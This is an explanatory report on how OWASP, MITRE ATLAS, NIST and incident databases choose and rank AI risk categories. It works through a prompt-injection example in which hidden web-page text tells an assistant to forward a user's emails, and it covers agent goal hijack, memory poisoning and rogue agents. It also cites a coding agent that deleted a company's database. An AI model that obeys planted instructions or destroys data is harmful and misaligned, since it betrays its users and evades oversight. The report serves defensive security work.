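# How crowdsourced AI risk taxonomies choose their categories and priorities

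## What the lists contain and who keeps them

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of named categories for the things that can go wrong with AI systems. Developers, auditors and insurers use these taxonomies, along with public records of attacks and failures, to decide what to test for and guard against. Volunteers choose the contents of some of these lists by nomination and vote, while editors or an institution's staff choose the rest.

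The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of the ten most critical risks for applications that use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

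Prompt injection is input that makes a language model depart from its developer's instructions. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarize a web page, and the page's author has hidden an instruction in white text on a white background to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. The assistant combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page's text into a single text for the model. The model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are material to summarize, so if the assistant has access to email, it may forward the messages. An attacker can also type such an instruction into a chat window. OWASP's definition does not require an attacker, since a legitimate user's input can have the same effect.

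Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a carelessly written program runs it. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that language models have no equivalent, so every defense lowers the probability of a successful injection "without reaching zero". Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, initially thought developers could largely avoid prompt injection with enough care, as they can SQL injection, but no longer thinks so, according to the same article.

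### Four kinds of entry

The lists differ in what they contain, which makes it harder to compare a vote with a count of incidents. An entry on a list may be a risk category, a vulnerability, an attack technique or an incident.

A risk category names a general way that things go wrong, without referring to a particular product or event. For example, "Sensitive information disclosure", second on OWASP's list, covers any LLM system that exposes confidential data through an unauthorized channel, whether the data are medical records or passwords.

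A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot office assistant that could have let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an employee an email. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

A technique is a method an attacker uses to reach a goal. One technique is data poisoning, in which the attacker plants doctored examples in the data a model learns from.

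An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, though the exact definition varies by database. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

One event can produce entries of all four kinds. If the hidden line in the web page works, the attacker's method is a technique, the gap in that assistant is a vulnerability, and the leak of the emails is an incident. An analyst might file that incident under prompt injection or under sensitive information disclosure. But readers can't infer the total for one kind from the total for another. Attackers can use a single technique against hundreds of products, and a vulnerability may lead to a thousand incidents or to none. Some incidents, like Air Canada's, involve no attacker.

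The security industry has recorded vulnerabilities in ordinary software in a common register, the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), since 1999. The American research company MITRE runs it with US government funding. Anyone who finds a flaw can report it to one of several hundred organizations authorized to assign numbers, often the maker of the product itself. The flaw then gets a permanent number, which for EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711, and a public record of the product affected. Severity scores are assigned separately. A companion catalog, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), covers types of flaw instead of individual ones. The CVE system works best for flaws that a maker can patch. It suits prompt injection less well, because the underlying weakness belongs to language models in general, while CVE numbers go to the particular products in which someone has shown it does damage.

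Lists also differ in whether they rank their entries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes twelve risks of generative AI in a 2024 document, AI 600-1, and arranges them alphabetically. A reader can use the list to name a problem and to check that they haven't forgotten any, but not to decide which to tackle first. OWASP numbers its ten risks from most to least pressing, and that ranking could be wrong even if all ten categories are sound.

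### The top-ten format

OWASP published its first Top 10 in 2003, for web applications. The LLM list is modeled on it and, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains, covers LLM software the way the original covers web applications. The 2026 edition has these entries, in the order that SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives:

1. Prompt injection.
2. Sensitive information disclosure.
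3. Excessive agency: harm that becomes possible when a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.
4. Supply chain: flaws in the models, data and software that a developer takes from others.
5. Data and model poisoning: tampering with a model or with what it learns from.
6. Unbounded consumption: uncontrolled use that disrupts a service, runs up its costs or lets an attacker copy the model.
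7. Misinformation: false or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a decision.
8. Hidden context exposure: leaks of the instructions and other material that a developer gives the model but does not show the user.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the numerical indexes that applications use to find documents for a model.
10. Improper output handling: passing what a model writes to other software without checking it.

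The list has only ten places, so a risk can rise only if another falls, and a fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone thinks the risk has shrunk. Improper output handling went from fifth in 2025 to tenth in 2026 even though OWASP widened the category's scope. Advait Patel, who created DockSec, another OWASP project, described the drop to ReversingLabs as "a relative move on a crowded list".

Each entry's label includes its rank and year, so a label cited without its year is ambiguous. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists LLM07:2025 as system prompt leakage and LLM07:2026 as misinformation.

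### The keepers

OWASP is a nonprofit foundation for software security. Its members elect a seven-person board for two-year terms (OWASP, *Global Board*). The LLM list belongs to OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which began in May 2023 as the list itself and had taken its present name by April 2025. That month, IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond Top 10* (2025) reported that the project had more than 600 contributing experts from over 18 countries. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that the project had passed 30,000 members. That figure is for members on LinkedIn; the 2026 list had hundreds of contributors.

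Contributors need not be OWASP members, and OWASP's *Project Governance* sets no selection process for them. The project settles most questions by "lazy consensus", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects for at least 72 hours. In a formal vote, everyone may voice an opinion, but only the heads of working groups, the core management team and the project's own board have binding votes. Sitting directors and the core team elect new directors, and the board can rewrite the governance rules on its own. These rules cover how the project is run; practitioners rank the risks in a separate poll.

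The money comes partly from the foundation, whose support is limited, and partly from companies. OWASP's price list for a year's sponsorship ranges from $7,500 for a small startup at the lower level to $35,000 for a company of more than 1,000 employees at the higher level. The sponsors include HiddenLayer and Straiker, which both sell security for AI systems. OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* promises sponsors logo placement and joint webinars, and states that sponsorship has no effect on governance. Commercial interests could still influence the list through its volunteers, since many of the people who know these attacks best work for companies that sell defenses against them. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at one such company, Exabeam. The governance rules do not stop a sponsor's employees from contributing or earning a binding vote.

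MITRE is a not-for-profit company that runs the CVE system and operates research centers for the US government. Its AI list, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), catalogs attackers' goals, which it calls tactics, and their techniques. MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS also includes mitigations and case studies. MITRE (2023) reports that in one case, which an outsider submitted, attackers caused more than $77 million in losses by defeating a facial recognition system that a foreign tax authority used.

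Companies do a large share of the work on ATLAS. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense was the first initiative of a foundation that MITRE created in 2019 to bring in private-sector resources. In 2024 the Center started a project, Secure AI, so that its members could strengthen the catalog. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen companies for their contributions, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. The project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now releases updates every month, whereas OWASP has published three editions of its LLM list since 2023.

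NIST is a taxpayer-funded US government agency. Its staff write its AI guidance and usually invite the public to comment on a draft before finalizing it.

Several organizations keep lists of AI incidents. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone may submit an event, and editors review each submission before adding it. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives the database's size as 759 incidents and more than 3,500 reports as of September 2024. There are more reports than incidents because several news stories often cover the same incident.

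AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. On the same date, it held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues", and reserved its data on harms for premium members. Its total is larger partly because it includes more kinds of events. One entry concerns smog from the gas turbines at a data center of the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene would exclude this entry because no AI application caused the smog.

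The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body funded by its member states, runs an incident monitor that gathers news reports automatically. The monitor did not accept outside submissions at the time of Agarwal and Nene's survey. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a volunteer effort, is much smaller. Agarwal and Nene counted about 40 vulnerabilities in it, some of them general ways in which models fail and others reports of specific failures. AVID sorts them under security, ethics and performance.

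University researchers launched the MIT AI Risk Repository in 2024 with more than 700 risks, which they extracted from 43 existing frameworks and sorted into their own categories. Companies also fund and publish their own taxonomies. IBM has its AI Risk Atlas, and in 2025 Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of the ways AI agents fail.

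### How far each list is crowdsourced

A "crowdsourced" list may let outsiders propose entries, decide which entries to accept, or both. Volunteers do much of both for OWASP's LLM list. The AI Incident Database lets the public only propose entries. ATLAS works in much the same way, although people more often think of it as an institution's product. Outsiders submit techniques and case studies, and MITRE controls what is published. The two differ more in who contributes. Security teams at large companies supplied much of what is new in ATLAS, while anyone who has read a news story can submit an entry to the AI Incident Database. NIST gives outsiders even less power, letting them only comment on a text that its staff have drafted.

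| Keeper and list | Unit listed | Who proposes | Who decides | Ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, Top 10 for LLM Applications | Risk category | Any volunteer | Practitioners by vote, with incident data as a check since 2026 | Yes, 1 to 10 |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Technique, with mitigations and case studies | Member companies, researchers, the public | MITRE | No |
| MITRE, CVE | Vulnerability in a product | Anyone who finds a flaw | An authorized organization, often the product's maker | No |
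| NIST, AI 600-1 | Risk category | NIST staff, with public comment | NIST | No |
| Responsible AI Collaborative, AI Incident Database | Incident | Anyone | Its editors | No |
| AIAAIC | Incident or controversy | Anyone | Its editors | No |
| OECD, incident monitor | Incident in the news | Software that scans the news | OECD | No |
| AVID | Vulnerability or failure mode | Anyone | Its maintainers | No |
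| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risk taken from other frameworks | The research team, with readers' suggestions | The research team | No |
| Company taxonomies | Risk category or failure mode | Staff | The company | Usually not |

OWASP's list is the only one here with a fixed ranking and the only one that practitioners vote on. The ranking and the vote are probably connected, since no definition can settle whether poisoned training data should rank above runaway costs. Until 2026, OWASP could base that order only on its contributors' judgment. By contrast, an editor can decide whether an event counts as an AI incident by reading about it and applying a definition.

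## How OWASP volunteers nominate and vote on risks

ChatGPT wrote most of the first draft of OWASP's LLM list. In the spring of 2023 Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the software security company Contrast Security, was collecting research on attacks against language models and using ChatGPT to summarize it. He showed ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's list for web applications and asked for a top ten for LLMs in the same format, as he recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer, who had written OWASP's first Top 10. He didn't tell Williams that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to propose it as an OWASP project, and the foundation approved it in May.

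### The 2023 edition

Wilson advertised the project on LinkedIn. Less than two weeks later, the working group had 260 people and he had set them an eight-week schedule, he said in an interview on The Application Security Podcast, *OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*. By the time they finished, the group had grown to nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of whom contributed actively, according to OWASP. They came from AI companies, security companies, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities.

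The volunteers brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 threats, which they cut to ten in several rounds of voting. Sub-teams of at least twelve experts then examined each of the ten entries. OWASP (2023) published a release candidate for a last round of public comment, and version 1.0 came out in early August. Far fewer people wrote the text than voted on it. Gavin Klondike, a security consultant on the core team, drafted the top two entries with a couple of colleagues.

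The volunteers also voted on the order, a process that Wilson said involved "a lot of spreadsheets." In The Application Security Podcast's *OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, he said that prompt injection came first because it was the most exploitable weakness at the time. John Sotiropoulos, another member of the core group, gave a different reason in Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. He said that developers face prompt injection whatever model they use, whereas insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only applications with plugins (add-ons that let a model call outside services). These two criteria can conflict, since a flaw in a rarely used plugin may be very easy to exploit.

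Contributors also disagreed about what belonged on the list. Wilson had not expected so much argument over what counts as a vulnerability. Some contributors said that excessive agency, which entered the list in eighth place, was not a security problem, while others thought it was the biggest one on the list.

The list also changed in response to events. OpenAI released the official version of its plugin system while the volunteers were working. The first draft had no entry on plugins, but one "climbed its way on pretty quickly", in Wilson's words, because people were seeing real exploits.

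The case for voting was strong in 2023 because ChatGPT had been public for only a few months, so there was little history of failures to count. Existing vulnerability records were also a poor fit because they suit flaws that a product either has or lacks, whereas every language model is open to prompt injection to some degree. Mello reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* that Wilson's team was still trying to match LLM risks to CVE descriptions in early 2024, and that some of the descriptions had no good way to record those risks.

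Waiting for better data would have left developers without advice while they were adding language models to their products. Wilson told ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* that guidance was so scarce that the most important thing was to publish something. He also thought that a list that took a year to write would be out of date by the time it appeared. There was demand for the list even before OWASP had published a finished version, and the US Department of Health and Human Services cited version 0.5 in July.

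OWASP's list for web applications draws on large vulnerability datasets, but the project also surveys experts. One category, the mishandling of exceptional conditions, had ranked just below the top ten for years until the survey moved it onto the list. Brian Glas, one of the project's leaders, defended the survey in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, saying that a list built purely from data "would only be looking into the past".

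### The 2025 edition

OWASP published the second edition in November 2024, after a longer and more formal procedure. The process began early that year with a survey about the existing list and possible additions. More than 100 people responded, and about three-quarters of them were new to the project or followers who were becoming active. Respondents' leading concern was data privacy. Many wrote that their companies were interested in the project, and Wilson noted that a lot of these companies were AI security startups.

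In April, OWASP (2024) set out the stages:

1. Vote on the existing entries (second half of April).
2. Call for new entries (mid-May to mid-June).
3. Vote on the new entries (second half of June).
4. Merge overlapping entries and narrow the field (second half of July).
5. Analyze data and vote on the ranking (August).
6. Clean up the text and publish (September, for release on October 1).

Anyone could propose an entry by uploading a completed template to the project's public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Contributors did not have to show that the problem had ever occurred. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) told them that "There are no limits!" and that they only had to complete the template and follow the file-naming conventions.

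The call produced 34 candidates, which OWASP (2024) described in its June newsletter. They included deepfakes, the misuse of cloned voices and "embedding inversion" (recovering private text from the numbers an application uses to represent it). Some were near-duplicates, such as "unrestricted resource consumption" and "resource exhaustion", and three were proposals to rewrite existing entries. OWASP invited newsletter readers to vote on whether to add each candidate, combine it with an existing entry or ignore it.

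In July, OWASP (2024) reported the trends in the vote. Prompt injection had very high priority, as expected. Candidates about agents did well, as did those about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents and passes them to the model. Two overlapping candidates on system prompt leaks also did well. System prompts are the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Krishna Sankar, who edited the newsletter, suggested covering these leaks by adding to three existing entries, but they got their own entry instead.

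The core team did most of the narrowing between the public votes. By September 27, the field of 34 proposals had shrunk to four "emerging candidates" on the submissions page: RAG, backdoor attacks, system prompt leakage and insecure design. The page also listed nine existing entries, each with a named lead. Insecure plugin design was marked for removal, without a stated reason.

That ballot had twelve candidates, and OWASP (2024) asked voters to choose ten by October 15. The twelve were probably the eight remaining entries and the four emerging candidates. Ten of those correspond to the published list, and the other two, backdoor attacks and insecure design, did not get entries. If this is the right set of twelve, the last public vote decided only which two to leave out and perhaps the order of the rest.

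It is unclear how ten choices per voter became a ranking. If the ballot recorded only which risks each voter chose, it would have given little information about their order. If 100 people each chose ten of the twelve candidates, the average candidate would get about 83 votes, and a risk that everyone chose would get 100. Someone who thinks prompt injection is ten times as serious as misinformation would tick the same boxes as someone who thinks they are equally serious.

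OWASP (2024) dates the official document November 17, 2024. The table compares it with the 2023 list.

| 2023 rank and entry | 2025 rank and entry | What changed, with any recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1. Prompt injection | Very high priority in the summer vote |
| 2. Insecure output handling | 5. Improper output handling | Core team wanted "insecure" out of the names |
| 3. Training data poisoning | 4. Data and model poisoning | Renamed |
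| 4. Model denial of service | 10. Unbounded consumption | Widened to include unexpected costs |
| 5. Supply chain vulnerabilities | 3. Supply chain | Moved up |
| 6. Sensitive information disclosure | 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Repeated leaks, according to Wilson |
| 7. Insecure plugin design | Removed | No stated reason |
| 8. Excessive agency | 6. Excessive agency | Widened because of the growing use of agents |
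| 9. Overreliance | 9. Misinformation | A contributor had argued that overreliance and false output are separate problems |
| 10. Model theft | Removed as a separate entry | In the 2026 list, unbounded consumption covers copying a model |
| None | 7. System prompt leakage | Real exploits and many requests |
| None | 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Requests for guidance on RAG |

OWASP (2024) cited real exploits and community demand as its reasons for adding system prompt leakage. For the other new entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, it cited requests for guidance on a technique that had become common. Such requests are a good reason to write guidance but weak evidence that a risk is among the ten most serious, since developers may ask about a technology simply because it is new to them.

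In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, Wilson attributed the rise of sensitive information disclosure to repeated incidents in which models or compromised systems had exposed data. Participants in the early survey were already concerned about privacy, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the incidents and how much from that concern.

OWASP had planned to use more data. It appointed a lead for data-gathering methods and invited companies and researchers to contribute data between May 20 and June 30, which Sankar wrote would "form the basis for v2". But Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time the project had enough data to inform its decisions. The 2025 ranking therefore rested on judgment, even though OWASP had scheduled data analysis alongside the ranking vote.

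### The Top 10 for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The project's Agentic Security Initiative had been publishing on the subject since February, starting with a taxonomy of threats and mitigations. Sotiropoulos, head of AI security at the IT company Kainos, chaired the new list. His co-lead, Keren Katz, managed AI security at Tenable, which sells security software.

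The new list has these entries:

1. Agent goal hijack: redirecting an agent, for example with hidden prompts.
2. Tool misuse: bending an agent's legitimate tools to destructive ends.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: using leaked credentials or excess permissions.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: poisoned components that an agent loads as it runs.
5. Unexpected code execution: getting an agent to run an attacker's code.
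6. Memory and context poisoning: planting material that changes an agent's later behavior.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: forged messages between agents.
8. Cascading failures: errors that spread and grow through automated systems.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: persuasive explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions.
10. Rogue agents: agents that conceal what they do or act on aims of their own.

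Accounts differ on the number of contributors. OWASP's announcement (2025) reported input from more than 100 people, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments, which helped improve an early public draft. A named expert review board also evaluated the list. Its members came from public bodies, including NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and Oracle. One member, Michael Bargury, is a founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

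Such reviewers add expertise, but the project's leaders choose them. Under OWASP's governance document, the lead of an initiative may form a review board to give feedback or help validate the work. If contributors cannot reach consensus, the decision goes first to the lead, then to the core team, and then to the board. These rules give a few people more control over decisions than the voting rounds for the LLM list did.

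Neither the announcement nor the article by Sotiropoulos and his colleagues mentions a ranking vote or explains why goal hijack comes first and rogue agents last. Both cite expert review and real events as reasons to trust the list. The article names an example for six of the ten entries, but none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust. Its example for rogue agents is the "Replit meltdown", in which a coding agent deleted a company's database in 2025.

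Sotiropoulos and colleagues conclude that these "are not theoretical risks". The examples support that for some entries, but a single event shows only that a failure can happen, not that it is common. The example for the first entry is EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed before it affected any customers, so it is evidence of a vulnerability, not of harm. The agents list thus has a higher standard for entries than the 2024 call for candidates did, but examples like these do not establish how the entries should be ranked.

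### What a vote can and cannot capture

A vote of practitioners can identify risks that no database records yet. Professional testers of LLM applications see weaknesses that their clients never make public, and may notice a new attack months before anyone records an incident. Wilson wanted the 2024 survey to find emerging risks "that may not be showing up in our data". Votes can also reflect severity, since a participant can rank a rare but disastrous failure above a common but minor one.

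The volunteers are not a representative sample of the people who build or use LLM applications. Volunteering probably favors people whose work or business depends on AI security, and adding more volunteers does not correct this if they come from the same circles. Rock Lambros, a consultant who joined near the end of work on the 2025 list, said in ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* that anyone can join any group at any time, and that the project values everyone's view. So a newcomer who has read about an attack may have as much say as a specialist who has spent years studying it.

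Familiarity may also influence the result. People tend to judge a danger as more likely when examples come easily to mind, and Klondike said in 2023 that prompt injection had been "front of mind" ever since ChatGPT came out. Insecure plugin design, which joined the list amid news coverage of plugin attacks and disappeared in the next edition, may be another example. The volunteers could have been right both times, as the technology was changing quickly, but votes alone can't show whether the risk or the attention to it had changed. The 2026 edition provides a partial check by giving recorded incidents a quarter of the weight. According to Invicti, voters had put misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by recorded incidents.

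The list is limited to ten entries mainly for readers' benefit. In June 2024 OWASP asked whether it should grow to 20 or even 40. Sandy Dunn, a security executive on the core team, argued for ten because readers can absorb that many: "as soon as you give me 20, I want to hide under my desk". She added that ten entries don't mean there are only ten risks. The limit is sensible for a starting point, but it becomes a problem if a company treats the eleventh risk as unimportant, because the procedure doesn't require a large gap between tenth and eleventh place.

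OWASP has not published a test that an entry must pass, such as a minimum number of demonstrated attacks or a threshold of expected damage. The 2024 instructions come closest with a remark that names should "align to what defines a vulnerability", which concerns wording. A rejected contributor therefore has no standard to appeal to, and an outsider cannot check whether the volunteers applied one consistently. The absence of a test does have an advantage, because a strict evidence requirement in 2023 might have kept out excessive agency, which critics doubted was a security problem at all. By 2026 it had climbed to third, a rise that both the vote and the incident data supported.

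### Vendors among the volunteers

Security companies have a commercial stake in the list because it helps determine what their customers want to buy. Dunn noted that sellers of AI security products show how they defend against each of the ten entries. Wilson had expected this in 2023. He said that Contrast, like other makers of security tools, told customers it helped them with OWASP's list for web applications, and that AI had until then lacked a list for everyone to aim at. A company that sells a filter for prompt injection would gain from keeping prompt injection at the top.

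OWASP announced its sponsorship program in November 2024, together with the 2025 list. The first eleven sponsors all sold security or data-protection products or services, and they ranged from Lakera, an AI security startup, to Palo Alto Networks, a large security company. The final vote had closed a month earlier, so sponsorship fees are unlikely to have affected the 2025 ranking.

However, some sponsors already had a say through their staff. Itamar Golan, the head of Prompt Security, was on the core team in April 2024, and the company said it had supported the project from the start. PromptArmor said it contributed its own threat research.

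According to OWASP, F5 and WitnessAI became sponsors at the higher level in September 2026, and Evoke Security and Mondoo joined at the lower one. F5 had recently bought Calypso AI, an earlier sponsor. Calypso AI was one of five former sponsors that OWASP (2026) listed in March as having been acquired by large security companies. OWASP presented the acquisitions as a sign of the role its frameworks had played "in shaping the AI security market", which also confirms that the lists affect the fortunes of companies that help to write and fund them.

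The OWASP Foundation adopted its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) three weeks before the final vote on the 2025 list closed. The policy requires everyone who takes part in OWASP's activities to declare actual or perceived conflicts and to step away from the discussions and decisions concerned. Its detailed procedure covers only directors, principal officers, employees and members of committees with powers delegated by the board, and it deals mainly with transactions between OWASP and outside parties.

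If an ordinary volunteer votes on the ranking of a risk that their employer sells protection against, the general duty on conflicts of interest applies, but the detailed procedure does not. The GenAI project's own governance document has no clause on conflicts. Applying the general duty strictly would be difficult because it could exclude a large share of the people who know these attacks best. A less drastic option would be to publish each voter's employer or report vendors' votes separately.

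The project describes itself as "industry-neutral", and Scott Clinton, one of its leaders, said sponsorship helps it keep providing open and neutral resources. Contributors take part as individuals, and OWASP promises in *Becoming a Project Contributor* to name all significant contributors in the published work. The documents are free to copy and adapt.

The project has also made much of its work public. It posted the 2024 candidates, the raw results of the summer vote and a video of a core team discussion, and *OWASP-Survey* (Zimbres, 2024) linked to the data from the early survey. OWASP accepts corrections from anyone through its public repository, which credits the first version of the list to "Steve Wilson of Contrast Security". This is more than many standards bodies disclose. Readers can find out who wrote an entry and where they worked, but not whether their employer's interests affected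 their vote.

There is little direct evidence that vendors have skewed the list in their favor, and some of its content does not suit them. The 2026 edition, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past a model's defenses, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. A company that sells prompt injection filters would be unlikely to choose that message for its customers. But the advice is good for companies that sell controls on what agents can do, and several of those now sponsor or support the project.

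## How attacks enter MITRE ATLAS

Contributors to MITRE ATLAS have to show that an attack works, and MITRE then decides, without a vote, whether to add it. The evidence can come from a laboratory, a test on a realistic system or a real attack, and since September 2025 MITRE has graded each technique by the kind of evidence behind it. ATLAS covers only what attackers do, so it excludes failures that involve no attacker, such as that of Air Canada's chatbot.

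### What ATLAS took from ATT&CK

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. Its grid layout comes from ATT&CK. Each column represents a tactic (the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack) and lists the techniques that serve that goal.

Reconnaissance is the tactic of gathering information about a target. One of its techniques is searching open technical databases to learn what AI a company uses. The three sub-techniques are searching journals and conference proceedings, searching preprint repositories, and searching technical blogs. A mitigation, such as having a person approve an AI agent's actions, is a defense against one or more techniques. A case study describes one attack as a series of techniques.

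MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are "AI model access" and "AI attack staging". Model access can be as simple as using a product that contains the model. Staging is preparation, such as training a stand-in for the target model and crafting data to fool the target. Attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

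An attack on an AI system can also include ordinary hacking, so *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends that testers combine ATLAS with ATT&CK. They might use ATLAS to plan how to plant instructions in documents that a model will retrieve, and ATT&CK to plan the surrounding steps, such as abusing a stolen password.

### From submission to release

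The Secure AI project recently set up procedures to make it easier for outsiders to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. According to MITRE's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the ATLAS website automatically checks an uploaded case study against a template. This check can find missing fields, but it can't detect false claims.

MITRE itself judges the evidence for an attack. The new case studies in the 2024 release came from "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises", according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024). The evidence for a technique can be weaker, and CyberDefenders describes the minimum as published research or a documented incident. Neither standard requires an attack to be common or to cause serious damage.

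MITRE can also revise existing entries as the technology changes. In September 2025 it renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". OWASP's volunteers had dropped insecure plugin design from their list a year earlier, but ATLAS has no limit on the number of entries, so MITRE could keep its technique under a broader name.

MITRE publishes accepted entries in numbered releases, which used to come out irregularly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, only three of them in 2024. In 2026 MITRE switched to monthly releases, numbered by year and month. A monthly release may contain little that is new. The July 2026 file still gives May 27 as its modification date, so either little had changed since May or nobody had updated the field.

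MITRE has a stricter rule for ATT&CK. Its *Contribute* limits additions to behavior that real attackers have used and excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and methods that have appeared only in red-team exercises. Contributors must supply evidence of real use, name the closest existing entries and explain how their proposal differs. MITRE favors behavior that attackers commonly use and does not promise to accept, or even answer, every submission. It updates ATT&CK about every six months.

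Ordinary network attacks are common enough for MITRE to fill a large catalog under this rule. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The same rule would probably have left ATLAS very short in its early years, when few attacks on AI systems were known.

### Three grades of evidence

MITRE's maturity grades describe the level of evidence for a technique's use:

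- **Feasible:** someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** someone has shown that it is effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in a real-world incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

Only a realized technique would meet ATT&CK's standard.

The July 2026 data includes all three grades. Searching journals and conference proceedings for details of a victim's AI is graded "feasible". Collecting public datasets that the victim uses, or similar ones, is "demonstrated", meaning someone has done it in a realistic test. Acquiring public AI artifacts, the broader technique that includes collecting datasets, is "realized", so at least one real attacker has gathered public models, data or software to use against an AI system.

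Reading a journal is far easier than most attacks in ATLAS, and real attackers have almost certainly done it. It probably has a low grade only because no recorded incident shows them doing it. Grades therefore reflect recorded evidence, and can be too low if attackers hide their methods or victims don't report attacks.

The grades also don't show how often attackers use a technique. One incident is enough for "realized", so a technique that attackers have used once has the same grade as one that criminals use every day. The definition has no provision for lowering the grade if developers later make the attack useless.

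MITRE nevertheless suggests using the grades to set priorities. Cunningham and Dotter recommend the website's maturity filter for this, and MITRE has called maturity "a proxy for real-world likelihood". ATLAS doesn't rank its techniques, so a defender who is short of time may use the filter instead. The filter is a reasonable way to separate attacks that criminals have tried from those seen only in the laboratory, but it doesn't help a defender choose between two realized techniques.

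Of the first seven entries in the July file, two are labeled feasible, four demonstrated and one realized. All seven concern gathering public information, so they are not a fair sample of the matrix. But they show that ATLAS can list an attack without proof that anyone has carried it out for real.

A good demonstration gives a developer a working attack to test a chatbot with, but it is much less useful to an insurer estimating how many clients will suffer an attack next year. Researchers tend to choose new or prominent targets and to publish their successes. They also don't need to make money from an attack, while a criminal who does may find it easier to steal a password. If ATLAS lists twice as many techniques for one tactic as for another, the reason may be that researchers found that tactic more interesting.

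### Growth and outside contributors

ATLAS has grown much faster since agents became common. The first two rows below come from release notes by MITRE (2021) and from its September 2025 update. For 2026, AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* counts 101 techniques in MITRE's May data. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, gives a total of 170, citing ATLAS, which probably includes sub-techniques. The figure of 69 sub-techniques is 170 minus 101.

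| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not stated | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

MITRE added 20 case studies in the four years after the launch, then another 24 in about a year. The number of techniques and sub-techniques per case study fell from 3.6 in 2021 to about 3.0 in 2026, so by this crude measure the catalog has not grown faster than its evidence.

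Much of ATLAS's recent growth came from the agent security company Zenity, which had already published an open-source catalog called the AI Agents Attack Matrix. Zenity worked with MITRE to adapt 14 techniques and sub-techniques from the catalog for the September 2025 release. These include planting material in an agent's memory, changing its configuration files and using its tools to send data out of a company.

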